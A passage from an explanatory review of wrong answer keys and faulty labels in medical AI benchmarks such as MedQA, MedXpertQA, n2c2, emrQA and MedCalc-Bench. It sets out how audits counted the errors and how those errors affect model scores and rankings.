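The physicians also moved towards the answer key once they saw it. Any two physicians' answers overlapped by about 50% beforehand and about 75% afterwards. The 2.9% figure is therefore a rough estimate. It is too low if the physicians deferred to the key rather than being reminded of something they knew. It could also be too high, because they were generalists answering questions from many specialties and nobody had told them to look anything up.

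Google's audit didn't test whether the errors affected the ranking of models. Med-Gemini's 91.1% was a record at the time, 0.9 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4 with a specialized prompting method. That lead is about 11 questions, so six changed labels could reverse it if they all fell on questions that the two systems answered differently. The physicians rejected about 37 answer keys, but Saab and colleagues re-scored only their own model, and GPT-4 might have gained just as much from the exclusions.

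*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), another audit from the same year, examines a general-knowledge benchmark that includes medical subjects. The researchers labelled a subset of its questions by type of error and, where they could find a question's original source, used it to confirm the error. This method works well when someone copied the answer key wrongly, but it can't detect a mistake in the source itself. The researchers concluded that the proportion of errors was not negligible and that fixing the benchmark automatically was difficult, even with the error types as a guide. They did not replace the existing keys with the annotators' suggested answers.

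### What the defects look like

*Medmarks* reports a more recent review, in which one practising physician read samples from four of its test sets: MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA (yes-no-maybe questions about research abstracts) and CareQA (another set of healthcare exam questions). The paper includes 15 of the questions that the physician faulted, but it gives no sample size, selection method or error rate, and it describes no second reviewer or way of settling disputes. The examples therefore illustrate kinds of defects but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

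The three MedQA examples all refer to something that isn't included. One is about what to do next for a 63-year-old man with chest pain, low blood pressure and a fast, irregular pulse. It mentions an electrocardiogram (ECG) that isn't in the test set, and the physician judged that nobody could answer without it. That may be too strict, because a patient this unstable with such a pulse usually needs an immediate electric shock to restore the rhythm, so someone used to exams could guess the answer from the text alone.

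Consistent with this, Saab and colleagues found that removing the questions with missing information did not significantly change Med-Gemini's accuracy, while removing those with wrong answer keys had the largest effect of any exclusion. A missing image therefore seems to have little effect on a model's accuracy. But it changes what the question measures, because a model that can't read an ECG can still answer correctly. Some models may also have been trained on the question and its answer.

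MedMCQA excludes questions that relied on images, and most of the physician's six examples from it are garbled instead. One asks for the correct blade angle for cleaning teeth below the gum, but its four options are just "A", "B", "C" and "D". Another asks which condition calls for "blockers", presumably beta-blockers. A third asks for the concentration of tropicamide, an eye drop that widens the pupil, and offers 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 without units. Pharmacies commonly stock the drops at 1%, so 0.01 may be a "1%" that lost its percent sign when someone copied the question. A model could get this question right by working out how the text was damaged, which tests little medical knowledge.

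Some of the physician's objections do not mean the answer key is wrong. A CareQA question describes a diabetic patient with a fever and a large, painful swelling near the anus, where the skin has started to die. The physician agreed with the key's answer, surgical drainage, but noted that the patient should also get antibiotics, and no option includes both. Drainage is still the best of the four options, so a model that knows the full treatment would choose it and be marked correct.

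The PubMedQA examples may not affect any scores. One is a paper's title about patients sent unnecessarily to a trauma centre, with "Do" added in front and a question mark at the end. It appears to come from the part of PubMedQA in which software turned titles into questions by adding "is", "are", "do" or "does". *Medmarks* scores models on 500 questions from a different part, in which people labelled the answers and the titles were already questions.

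The *Medmarks* team also found poor reference answers in its open-ended tests, where language models grade the responses. Some of the newer graders had enough medical knowledge to correct a bad reference answer, which the team called both a benefit and an issue. A model can then get credit for a right answer that conflicts with the reference, but only if the grader corrects the reference.

### Why hard questions attract wrong keys

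Many newer test sets keep only questions that models find difficult. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MedXpertQA*, started with 37,543 questions from sources such as US licensing exams, specialist board exams and image quizzes, and reduced them to 4,737 by difficulty. They measured the difficulty for people with the Brier score, which compares the key with the share of examinees who chose each option:

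Brier score = (1/N) × the sum over all N options of (key − share choosing the option)²

The score is the average squared difference between the share of examinees who choose each option and the key, which is 1 for the option marked correct and 0 for the others. A higher score means a harder question. Suppose that 80% of examinees choose B on a five-option question and 5% choose each of the others. If B is marked correct, the score is (0.2² + 4 × 0.05²)/5, or 0.01, which indicates an easy question. If D is wrongly marked correct, the score is (0.95² + 0.8² + 3 × 0.05²)/5, or 0.31, and the question looks very hard.

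The model-based filter also tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys. Zuo and colleagues dropped a question if any of several small models answered it correctly four times out of four, and kept the questions that every model got wrong. A model that always gives the right answer to a question with a wrong key is marked wrong every time. If 1% of the original 37,543 keys were wrong and all of those questions passed both filters, they would make up about 8% of the 4,737 that remained. The real figure is probably lower, because many of the questions had at least 500 recorded answers, and with that many users a wrong key has a good chance of drawing complaints.

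After removing near-duplicates, the team had licensed physicians review all 4,683 remaining questions in several rounds. The reviewers deleted 223 questions, or 4.8%, and corrected most of the others they flagged. The published defect counts add up to 968, with 528 in the text part and 440 in the part with images. If no question had more than one defect, 21% of the questions would have been defective.

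This is not the error rate of US medical exams, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reworded the questions before the review to make it less likely that models had seen them in training. They had also added wrong answers to bring the text questions up to ten options each. Of the 528 defects in the text part, 399 fall under "inapplicable options". The largest group in the image part is "information inconsistency", with 217. There is no category for wrong answer keys. The counts are more informative about what happens when language models rewrite exam questions. For example, an option added as a wrong answer can be defensible, which leaves a sound question with two correct answers.

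The effect of picking hard questions also shows up in Google's relabelling of MedQA. Med-Gemini missed about 113 of the 1,273 questions. Its accuracy before and after the exclusions implies that about 16 of the 85 or so questions excluded by unanimous vote were among those misses. The same calculation for the majority vote gives about 42 of 266. The share of questions that the physicians would exclude therefore varies widely:

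| Questions checked | Excluded by unanimous vote | Excluded by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 6.7% | up to 21% |
| Those that Med-Gemini answered as keyed | about 6% | about 19% |
| Those that Med-Gemini missed | about 14% | about 37% |

An auditor could use the same physicians' ratings to report that 6% or 37% of the questions were defective. The higher figures come from checking only the questions that a model failed. This finds wrong answer keys efficiently, but it overstates how common they are in the whole test and misses those that the model agreed with.

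Two physicians' first answers overlapped by 51% on the questions that Med-Gemini got right and by 36% on the ones it missed. This fits Dorner and Hardt's assumption that annotators make more mistakes on hard questions. It also means that the physicians' verdicts are least reliable on hard questions, where an auditor would most like to use them.

The audits also differ in what they count as a defect. Saab and colleagues counted an answer key as wrong if physicians still rejected it after seeing it. The physician who worked on *Medmarks* also checked for unclear wording and clinical relevance, and faulted a question about children walking and cycling in Louisiana as irrelevant, although its key may be correct. The MedXpertQA reviewers counted anything that needed an edit, including formatting.

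| Audit | Reviewers | Questions reviewed | How they settled disputes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saab and colleagues | 18 primary care physicians, at least 3 per question | All 1,273 in the MedQA test set | Votes of randomly drawn committees | 2.9% wrong keys, 3.8% missing information, 0.7% ambiguous |
| *Medmarks* | 1 practising physician | Samples of unstated size from four test sets | Single reviewer | 15 published examples, no rates |
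| Zuo and colleagues | Licensed physicians | All 4,683 that passed the filters | Several rounds of review | 223 deleted, 968 defects listed |

Only the first row gives the rate of wrong answer keys for a complete test set that had not been filtered by difficulty or rewritten with a language model.

### How much room is left at the top of MedQA

If 2.9% of the MedQA keys are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 97.1%. Sampling error gives a range of about 96.2% to 98.0%, not counting any mistakes by the Google physicians who checked the keys. The best score on the Vals AI leaderboard is o1's 96.52%, and 13 models score above 95%. The leaderboard's 2,000 questions must include some from outside the test set the physicians checked. But MedQA's test set is a random sample of its questions, so the error rate should be similar.

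At that rate, about 58 of the 2,000 keys are wrong. The leading model misses about 70 questions, only 12 more than a perfect model would, but its true accuracy depends on how many of the wrong keys it matched. If it gave the right answer to all 58 of those questions, its true accuracy would be 99.4%. If it matched all 58 wrong keys, those answers and its 70 misses would all be real mistakes, and its true accuracy would be 93.6%. Two models with the same score could therefore differ by almost six points in true accuracy.

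Med-Gemini gave the keyed answer on at least 21 of the 37 questions whose keys the physicians rejected, since only 16 of its misses were among the excluded questions. One possible reason is its training. Saab and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning for MedQA training questions, discarded the attempts that led to a wrong answer, and retrained it on the rest. Where the training keys shared a systematic error with the test keys, this procedure would keep only the arguments for the wrong answer, and the model could repeat them on the test. Another possibility is that the physicians were wrong to reject many of these keys.

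Bedi and colleagues report top MedQA scores of about 99%, above the estimated ceiling of 97.1%. A model that misses only 13 of the 1,273 test questions must have matched at least 24 of the 37 rejected keys. It may have memorized them, since MedQA has been public since 2020 and Vals AI warns that models may have trained on it. If the physicians were instead wrong to reject some of those keys, the true ceiling is higher. Until specialists recheck the 37 questions, a lead of 99% over 96% is weak evidence that one model has more medical knowledge than another.

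Scores on some of MMLU's medical subjects are also close to 100%. Zuo and colleagues cite a 2024 score of 99% for OpenAI's o1-preview on medical genetics, where a 1% error rate in the answer key could account for every answer marked wrong. MedMCQA appears to leave more room for improvement, since o1-preview scored 83.9% on it and 96.0% on MedQA. Some of that 12-point difference may come from garbled questions and old answer keys, but *Medmarks* gives no error rate from which to estimate how much.

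On the text part of MedXpertQA, o1 scored only 44.7% in 2025, on a sample of about 245 questions, a tenth of the total. Scores this low were not limited by a ceiling, but wrong answer keys could still have affected the order of the models. The next-best models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, scored 37.8% and 37.3%. Zuo and colleagues tested o3-mini only on the sample, where that half-point gap is roughly one question.

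## Re-annotation of clinical text

Labels on clinical notes can be wrong in more ways than the single recorded answer to an exam question, because the annotator has to decide which words to mark, where each marked phrase starts and stops, and what kind of information it contains. Teams that rechecked such labels report error rates from 4% to more than 60%. The rates differ partly because the teams counted different things.

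### How a marked phrase can be wrong

Researchers call a marked phrase a span. In the sentence "Take prednisone 20 mg daily for 3 weeks", a test of medication extraction might have four spans: "prednisone" as the drug, "20 mg" as its strength, "daily" as the frequency and "3 weeks" as the duration. An annotator can miss a span, draw its boundary in the wrong place or give it the wrong type. Guidelines can also be inconsistent, so annotators mark "3 weeks" in one note and "for 3 weeks" in another. Either choice is acceptable, but a model that marks durations the same way every time cannot match both.

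Many tests use exact-match F1, which counts a span as correct only if its boundaries and type both match the reference. Suppose a model returns the four spans above, but the reference has "for 3 weeks". Three spans match, but the model's "3 weeks" counts as a false positive and the reference's "for 3 weeks" as a false negative, so precision and recall are both 3/4, and F1 is 0.75. If the model had missed the duration, precision would be 3/3 and recall 3/4, for an F1 of 0.86. Leaving out the word "for" therefore lowers F1 more than missing the duration would.

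The table shows what a single fault in the reference does to the score of a model that extracts all four items correctly:

| Fault in the reference | Exact-match F1 | F1 if overlapping spans count as matches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "daily" left unmarked | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| "for 3 weeks" instead of "3 weeks" | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| "20 mg" marked as a dosage, not a strength | 0.75 | 0.75 |

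Some tests score each token (a word, number or punctuation mark) separately. The boundary difference then counts as an error on one token out of seven, which gives an F1 of 0.92.

The "for 3 weeks" example comes from real labels. *Med7* (Kormilitzin, Vaci and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that extracts seven kinds of medication detail and tests it on 202 hospital discharge letters from the 2018 n2c2 challenge, one of a series of competitions that supply researchers with annotated clinical notes. The reference labels included both forms of the phrase. The model's F1 was 0.893 with exact matching and 0.957 when partial overlaps counted as matches. For frequencies alone, the scores were 0.792 and 0.979, so nearly all of the model's apparent errors on frequencies were disagreements about where a phrase starts or ends.

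Lenient scoring can also hide real mistakes. Kormilitzin and colleagues give "Augmentin" and "Augmentin XR" as an example of a partial match, but XR is an extended-release form of the antibiotic with its own dosing.

### When new annotators disagree with the old labels

To check the n2c2 labels, Kormilitzin and colleagues had two annotators relabel ten of the test letters, following the challenge's official guidelines. The annotators agreed almost perfectly with each other (F1 of 0.989) but less well with the original labels (0.924). Overlapping spans counted as matches for both figures. Agreement with the original labels was lowest for dosages (0.801).

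The ten letters had about 1,480 original labels. The first new annotator left out 74 of them, drew different boundaries for 100, gave 28 a different type, and marked 97 items that the original annotators had not. If only exact matches counted, this annotator's F1 against the original labels would be about 0.86.

Nobody adjudicated the differences, so these figures measure disagreement rather than error. The original annotators may have been careless, or the two new ones may have learned to interpret the guidelines the same way during their training.

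Med7 scored higher against the original labels than the human annotators did, whether overlapping matches counted (0.957 against 0.924) or only exact ones (0.893 against about 0.86). The comparison is rough, since the model's scores cover all 202 letters and the annotators' only ten. Med7 had also trained on 303 letters from the same challenge, so its scores may be higher only because it learned the original annotators' habits.

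### When the vocabulary has no single right answer

After finding a span, software often has to match it to a concept in a standard medical vocabulary. Agrawal, O'Connell and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Benchmarking for Machine Learning of Clinical Entity Extraction*, examined the ten best entries in a 2019 n2c2 challenge on this task. The vocabulary included more than 400,000 clinical concepts, many of them nearly synonymous. The best entry matched the reference on 85.2% of spans. For 7.3% of spans, none of the ten matched it.

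Agrawal and colleagues found that many of the model's supposed errors were essentially synonyms of the reference answer. For "tube feeds", for example, all ten systems chose "tube feeding diet", while the reference was "tube feeding of patient". Most of these cases are better described as defective items than as label errors, since more than one answer is defensible. Agrawal and colleagues do not report what share of the errors were of this kind, so readers cannot correct the scores for them.

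Gaps in the vocabulary also make the boundaries inconsistent. The vocabulary has a concept for "severe asthma exacerbation" but none for "severe COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of a chronic lung disease. Annotators who mark the longest phrase that has its own concept will therefore include "severe" in the first case and omit it in the second. A model that learns from the second example may omit "severe" from the first and be marked wrong.

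Agrawal and colleagues labelled 11 sections of hospital notes under new rules, marking each compound phrase and also the shorter concepts inside it. They then ran cTAKES, a widely used open-source extraction program, on these sections. It found 74 of the 174 compound phrases in full, and in 54 of the other 100 it correctly identified a shorter concept. Under the older rules, all 54 (31% of the compound phrases) would have counted as errors. MetaMap, another extraction program, gained less from the new rules, so the choice of labelling rules can affect which program looks better.

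Partial credit isn't always deserved, though. One of the team's examples is "dirty UA", which means a urine test was abnormal. A program that extracts only "urinalysis" misses the abnormal result.

The annotators still disagreed under the new rules. Two of them marked 1,571 distinct spans in total, but both marked only about 1,150 of these (73%). Agrawal and colleagues attributed many of the differences to fatigue, as when an annotator missed a phrase they had marked earlier in the same note.

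### A correction that changed the winner

Unmarked repeats are also the most common fault in EBM-PICO, a set of abstracts from clinical trials. Its labels mark the participants, interventions and outcomes of each trial. Researchers need this information when they search thousands of papers for evidence on a treatment. Crowd workers labelled the 4,933 training abstracts, and experts labelled the 191 test abstracts.

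Dhrangadhariya and Müller (2023), in *Not so weak PICO*, checked 12,960 tokens from the training abstracts, about 1% of the total. They judged 23.4% of the participant tokens (554 errors), 20.2% of the outcome tokens (641) and 18.3% of the intervention tokens (708) to be mislabelled. Each percentage must be a share of the tokens in that class, because the same counts are only 4% to 5% of all 12,960 tokens.

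About a third of the 1,903 errors were repeated mentions that the annotators had left unmarked, and another 9% were phrases they had never marked. Stray punctuation, articles and conjunctions made up 11%. Most of the rest were phrases with too much detail, mentions too generic to be useful, and junk.

The 18% to 23% describes crowd workers' labels on training data, and the experts' test labels may well be better. Dhrangadhariya and Müller corrected the test set too, guided by the faults they had found, and scored their models on both versions. They had trained one model on the crowd workers' labels and another on labels that software generated from medical vocabularies and handwritten rules. The scores are token-level F1, in percent:

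| Class | Crowd-trained model, original test labels | Crowd-trained model, corrected | Rule-trained model, original | Rule-trained model, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73.0 | 74.4 | 66.7 | 76.1 |
| Interventions | 83.4 | 81.1 | 70.3 | 72.4 |
| Outcomes | 81.2 | 80.5 | 60.5 | 60.4 |

The crowd-trained model led by 6.3 points on participants with the original labels but trailed by 1.7 with the corrected ones. Its lead on interventions shrank from 13.1 points to 8.7, and its lead on outcomes hardly changed. So correcting the labels affected the ranking very differently across the three classes, even though their error rates were similar.

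Repeated terms may explain the reversal. Software that looks up terms in a vocabulary usually marks every occurrence of a term, whereas crowd workers often marked only one. If the original test labels also left out repeats, the rule-trained model's correct marks on those repeats would have counted as errors until the labels were corrected.

But the corrections may also have favoured the rule-trained model. The same team wrote the model's rules and corrected the test labels, and no second annotator checked the corrections. If the team's idea of what counts as a participant shaped both the rules and the corrections, the model would match the new labels partly for that reason. The final lead of 1.7 points on fewer than 200 abstracts is small enough that an independent annotator's labels could reverse it again.

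### A low error rate in Japanese case reports

The lowest published error rate comes from labels that two people had agreed on. Tsukiji, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition*, used about 20,000 Japanese case reports. Physicians first chose the diseases, symptoms and findings that mattered for the diagnosis in each case. Two nurses then independently marked the matching words and discussed every difference until they agreed.

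The team rechecked 200 randomly chosen test reports and found 8 (4%) in which at least one label needed correcting. With a sample of this size, the true rate could be from about 2% to 8%. Most errors were omissions or misplaced boundaries, and few involved a completely wrong concept.

The best of the 17 models in the study had an F1 of only 0.758, and faults in 4% of reports can explain little of the gap between that and a perfect score. Some of the remaining gap may not reflect model errors either, because the nurses' consensus records one choice of words where others would be clinically acceptable. Tsukiji and colleagues found such cases among the best model's apparent mistakes but did not count them.

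The top models scored within 0.003 of one another, and the team treated them as equal because of the uncertainty in the labels. That conclusion is right, but the 4% figure doesn't establish it, because the share of reports with a fault doesn't show which model the faults favour. A simpler reason to treat the models as equal is that each one's score varied by about 0.002 to 0.006 between different splits of the data.

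### Missing diagnosis codes in MIMIC-III

Most researchers who build automatic coding software train and test it on MIMIC-III, a free database of intensive care records covering 52,726 admissions to a Boston hospital. In *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard*, Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020) estimated that having two coders redo all the diagnosis codes would cost about $316,000 and take 115 weeks. They instead built a silver standard, a set of labels that software proposes and people only partly check.

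Their software, MedCAT, finds medical terms in text and links them to codes. They ran it on the list of diagnoses that appears in 92% of the discharge summaries, looking only for the 400 most common codes, and compared its output with the codes the hospital had assigned. For each of the ten most common codes, the hospital had possibly missed between 0% and 35% of occurrences. The code for hypertension, the most common, was missing from 3,312 admissions that appeared to list the condition, or 16% of its occurrences.

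A qualified coder and a doctoral student then checked 1,580 of the terms for which MedCAT had proposed a code that the hospital had not assigned. They marked 87.9% of them correct, with a kappa of 0.8. They checked at most ten examples of each code, however common it was, so this result doesn't show that 87.9% of the 3,312 hypertension codes are truly missing.

Even when a term has been read correctly, the hospital may have been right not to code it separately. For example, when a patient has both hypertension and chronic kidney disease, US coding rules generally call for a combined code instead of the ordinary hypertension code. Searle and colleagues suspect something similar with blood poisoning, where the coder may have used details from elsewhere in the note to choose a more specific code.

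On the other hand, the software read only one section of each summary, so it couldn't detect a missing code for a condition that doctors mentioned only elsewhere. The true rates could therefore be higher or lower than the published ones.

If all 3,312 hypertension codes are missing, the label for hypertension is wrong in about 6% of admissions, and all of these errors are missed diagnoses. As the example with 1,000 patients showed, such errors lower the more sensitive model's score more. The heart attack codes that Amponsah and colleagues studied contained far more false diagnoses than missed ones, so a correction that works for one disease may be wrong for another.

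The missing codes are also concentrated in complicated cases. Searle and colleagues found a correlation of 0.50 between the length of the diagnosis list and the number of apparently missing codes. They suggest that coders, who have to finish a minimum number of cases each day, miss more when there is more to code. A model that codes long lists thoroughly would then have correct codes counted as false positives, mostly for the sickest patients.

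### Question sets built from older labels

Researchers also turn existing labels into questions and answers, which can add new faults to those already there. The emrQA test set has more than a million questions about patient notes. It combines question templates with annotations from the i2b2 challenges, the predecessors of n2c2, and uses the whole line of text around each annotation as the answer.

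In many of the notes, lines break mid-sentence. In one example from *Clinical Reading Comprehension* (Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun, 2020), the right answer is that one antibiotic was changed to another. The recorded answer leaves out the first antibiotic and the change, but includes part of an unrelated sentence about the patient's temperature.

Yue and colleagues had two medical experts write their own answers to 50 questions from each of the two largest parts of emrQA. In the Relation part, 92% of the recorded answers matched the experts' exactly. In the Medication part, only 26% did, although the average overlap (F1) was 74.7%. The experts rated the recorded Medication answers an average of 3.9 out of 5, so most of them contained the key information but started or ended in the wrong place.

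The best model, DocReader, had an exact-match score of only 25.7% on the Medication test, but the medical experts would score about the same. Their score is based on just 50 questions, so it could be anywhere from about 15% to 40%.

The team also examined 50 of DocReader's errors in each part. In the Medication part, 78% contained the key information and differed only in their boundaries. Counting those answers as correct would have raised DocReader's score on the development questions from 29% to about 84%. The same change in the Relation part would have raised its score from 86% to about 95%. Most of the apparent 57-point gap between the two parts is due to how software cut the answers.

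Answer boundaries can also affect how models rank. On the Medication test, QANet scored higher than ClinicalBERT on exact matches (24.7% vs. 24.1%) but lower on F1 (67.3% vs. 69.1%). DocReader came first on both measures.

The highest rate of faulty answers comes from *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026), which used language-processing software to interpret the notes and produce the reference answers. A physician corrected 54 of them. Stinard, an emergency physician, wrote the test's 400 questions about 43 hospital patients, such as whether a condition is current or a drug changed between admissions, and later audited 120 of them. Each audited question appeared twice, with answers from two different systems, and one repeat brought the total to 241 records.

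44% of the records had a fully correct reference answer. In 29.5% the answer was wrong, and in another 19.5% it needed revision. Two outside physicians rated the references for 50 of the questions and found a larger share defective, at 61% and 64%.

The most common cause of error was the phrase "history of CHF". Doctors usually use it to mean that the patient has chronic heart failure, but the software treated the condition as resolved. Only 37% of the audited answers about past conditions were fully correct, compared with 70% of those about family history.

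None of the 31 audited answers about changes between admissions was fully correct, because the software had confused drugs ordered in hospital with those prescribed at discharge. Stinard's system still scored 96.7% on the 30 questions of this type when it was told each question's type, which shows that a system can score almost perfectly on a test set with wrong answers. The automatic marking looked only for keywords, so the score may reflect little more than the right vocabulary. Stinard left these questions out of the main automatic comparison.

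Errors in the reference answers do not seem to explain the system's lead over a language model without access to the notes. When Stinard marked the answers by hand, without being told which system had produced each one, the lead was 35 points. On the records whose reference answers were correct, it was 41. But Stinard designed both the test and the system, and did not re-score the models against a corrected set of answers.

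### One annotator per item

Some test sets have too few labels per item to estimate their error rate. The task in MedNLI is to decide whether a statement about a patient is definitely true, possibly true or definitely false, given a sentence from the patient's notes. Romanov and Shivade (2018), in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, had clinicians write one statement of each kind for every sentence, and labelled each statement with the kind its writer intended. Romanov and Shivade lacked the time and money for a second opinion on each item, so each of the 1,422 test items has a single annotator.

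In a pilot study, two clinicians labeled the same 552 items, with a kappa of 0.78. Since the three labels are equally common, they agreed on about 85% of the items and disagreed on about 80 items. Most of the disagreements were between "definitely true" and "possibly true". For example, one published item describes a patient who could not speak but seemed to understand well. The statement that the patient had aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, is labeled "definitely true", but a patient with a breathing tube would also fit the description.

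If the test items are like the pilot ones, a second clinician would dispute roughly 200 of them. Nobody knows how many of those labels are wrong. MedNLI also has a fault in its construction. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (Herlihy and Rudinger, 2021) showed that a simple classifier can score 62.6% without seeing the patient's notes, against 33.3% for guessing.

### Why the rates are not comparable

The same errors can give very different error rates, depending on whether tokens, spans or reports are counted. Suppose that 100 reports each have 300 tokens, including ten spans of three tokens that should be marked, and that in 40 of the reports an annotator left one token out of one span. The error rate is then 0.13% of all tokens, 1.3% of the tokens that should be marked, 4% of the spans, and 40% of the reports.

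An error rate per report can also be converted to an error rate per label. The Japanese corpus has about 150,000 labelled pairs from 20,000 reports, or 7 to 8 per report. If each of the eight faulty reports had one wrong label, only about 0.5% of the labels would be wrong.

Errors accumulate when an answer combines several facts. If an answer depends on four facts and the software gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four will be right only 81% of the time. A test such as ClinicalBench could therefore have many wrong answers even if the software used to produce them misread few phrases.

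| Dataset | Unit checked | Reviewers | Sample | Error rate or nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM-PICO, training part (Dhrangadhariya and Müller) | Token | The research team, with no second annotator | 12,960 tokens | 18.3% to 23.4% of the tokens in each class |
| Japanese case reports (Tsukiji and colleagues) | Report with at least one wrong label | The research team | 200 reports | 4% |
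| n2c2 2018 medication labels (Kormilitzin and colleagues) | Span | Two trained annotators | 10 letters | No error rate; F1 of 0.924 against the original labels |
| Notes labelled under new rules (Agrawal and colleagues) | Span | Two annotators | 11 note sections | No error rate; 27% of spans marked by only one annotator |
| MIMIC-III diagnosis codes (Searle and colleagues) | Occurrence of a code | Software, then a coder and a doctoral student | Diagnosis lists from 92% of summaries; 1,580 proposed codes checked by hand | 0% to 35% possibly missing for the ten most common codes |
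| emrQA, Medication part (Yue and colleagues) | Answer | Two medical experts | 50 answers | 74% not an exact match |
| emrQA, Relation part (Yue and colleagues) | Answer | Two medical experts | 50 answers | 8% not an exact match |
| ClinicalBench (Stinard) | Reference answer | One physician, the test's author | 241 records from 120 questions | 56% not fully correct, including 29.5% wrong |
| MedNLI pilot (Romanov and Shivade) | Sentence pair | Two clinicians | 552 pairs | No error rate; about 15% disagreement |

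The highest rates in the table are for answers that software assembled, and the lowest is for labels that two nurses had agreed on. Some of that difference may come from how the reviewers worked. The experts who checked emrQA wrote their own answers, so any difference in wording counted as a mismatch. The team that checked the Japanese reports compared existing labels with the text. People who can see an existing answer tend to accept it, as the physicians who relabelled MedQA did once they had seen the key.

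## Audits of a clinical risk-score benchmark

Two audits of MedCalc-Bench, which tests the calculation of medical scores from patients' notes, found many mistakes in its labels. Some came from language models that misread the notes, and others came from errors in the code that did the arithmetic. About a quarter of the labels in the original test set are probably wrong or belong to unanswerable questions.

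### From a patient note to a label

Each item pairs a note from a published case report with a request for one of 55 scores popular on MDCalc, a website of calculators for doctors. One score, LACE, estimates a patient's risk of dying or returning to hospital soon after discharge. A four-day stay adds 4 points, an emergency admission 3, a moderate burden of other illness 2, and two recent emergency visits another 2, for a total of 11.

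Researchers from the US National Institutes of Health and five medical schools published the benchmark in 2024. They used GPT-3.5 to match notes with suitable calculators and GPT-4 to extract the values each calculator needs. They wrote 55 Python scripts, one per calculator, to turn the values into a score. This produced 10,053 training items and 1,047 test items, and they reviewed the test items by hand.

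A model's numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the label, and a date must match exactly. The 5% margin helps with a lab calculation but not with a small whole number. If the LACE label is 11, an answer of 10 or 12 is wrong, so a single misread value in the label is enough to get an accurate model's answer marked wrong.

### Haemoglobin read as albumin

In one test item, a 58-year-old man with diabetes arrives at an emergency department with stomach pain and worsening breathlessness. The question asks for his albumin-corrected anion gap, which helps doctors find out why a patient's blood is too acidic. The usual formula is:

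corrected gap = sodium − chloride − bicarbonate + 2.5 × (4 − albumin)

One patient's note lists sodium as 136, chloride as 101 and bicarbonate as 5, so the anion gap before correction for albumin is 30, which is very high. The note gives no albumin level, but GPT-4 used the haemoglobin level, 17.1 g/dL, which is impossibly high for albumin. The script then calculated 30 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1), and the benchmark recorded −2.75 as the correct answer. The patient's blood pH was 6.95, which is life-threatening, but a negative gap would steer a doctor away from the ketoacidosis that his other results suggest.

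A model gets no mark for this item if it replies that the albumin level is missing, or if it assumes a normal level of 4 and answers 30. Only a model that repeats GPT-4's mistake can match the label, so the item is defective as well as mislabelled.

Another question asks for a sodium level corrected for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low, at 33 mg/dL. The label, 139.392, is what the standard formula gives (141 + 0.024 × (33 − 100)), but the correction has no medical meaning for this patient. A model that declines to answer scores lower than one that calculates the number, even though declining shows better judgement.

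### How the auditors counted the errors

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye and colleagues at Stanford audited the original version in three steps. First, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, check all 1,047 test labels. They gave it the note, the question, the label, GPT-4's extracted values and a description of the scoring rule, and let it search the web. They ran it five times on each item and flagged a label if at least four runs rejected it. This flagged 279 labels (26.6%) from 40 of the 55 calculators.

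The four-of-five rule protects good labels but misses some bad ones. If each run independently had a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good label, the rule would reject only 0.7% of good labels. But if each run had a 70% chance of catching a bad label, the rule would catch only 53% of them. The runs are not really independent, since they all use the same model. If Gemini misapplies a scoring rule in one run, it may make the same error in all five.

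A physician on the team then picked seven flagged items from his own field and agreed with Gemini's criticism of all seven. This is weak support because seven out of seven is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 59%, and he had read the criticism before he judged the label.

In the next step, Gemini received only the note and the question, without the old labels. It could search the web and run code, and it had to calculate the score or answer "unknown" if the note lacked something essential. The team again ran it five times and generally kept an answer if four runs agreed. They also accepted three matching answers if a fourth was close.

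The audit produced new labels for 887 of the 1,047 items. On 220 of them, the new value differed from the old one by more than 5%, and on another 66 the new label was "unknown". These 286 items are 27.3% of the test set, or 32.2% of the relabeled items. Ye and colleagues think the true error rate may be higher, because the 160 items on which Gemini's runs gave different answers are probably hard ones.

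They also find the similarity between 26.6% and 27.3% reassuring. The two procedures used different information, but both relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, so shared misreadings would affect both totals. Similar totals also don't mean that the same items failed each time.

### What the physicians found

Three physicians on the team then calculated their own answers to 50 of the 286 disputed items, with one physician per item. The old labels matched the physicians' answers on 10 items (20%) and the new labels matched on 37 (74%).

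The 20% applies only to 50 items that Ye and colleagues chose because the old and new labels disagreed most on them, so it does not estimate how many MedCalc-Bench labels are right. The two sets of labels agree on 601 other items. If the old labels were wrong on 80% of all 286 disputed items, that would be about 229 errors, or 22% of the test set. The old labels may be right more often on items where the disagreement is smaller. However, no physician checked the 160 items with no new label or the 601 on which the labels agree. GPT-4 and Gemini could have made the same mistake on some of those 601.

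The team also measured how far the labels were from the physicians' numbers, using the symmetric percentage error:

error = 2 × |label − physician's answer| / (|label| + |physician's answer|)

The average difference between the labels and physicians' scores, as a percentage of the mean of the two, fell from 72.7% for the old labels to 20.1% for the new. A difference of 72.7% corresponds to a label of 15 points where a physician gives 7, and 20.1% to about 11 points where a physician gives 9.

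Ye and colleagues estimate from these averages that the error across the full test set is at least 19.8% for the old labels and at most 9.3% for the new ones. Their calculation treats the old and new labels as nearly equal on all 761 items outside the disputed group, which can't be right for the 160 items that have no new label. Without those 160 items, the same method gives about 23% and 10%, so the estimated error is still much lower for the new labels.

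Some of the disagreements cannot be clearly resolved. Many notes cover weeks or months of a patient's care, and the question rarely specifies whether to use the values from admission, the worst day or discharge. A physician and a model can therefore get different scores by calculating correctly from different days.

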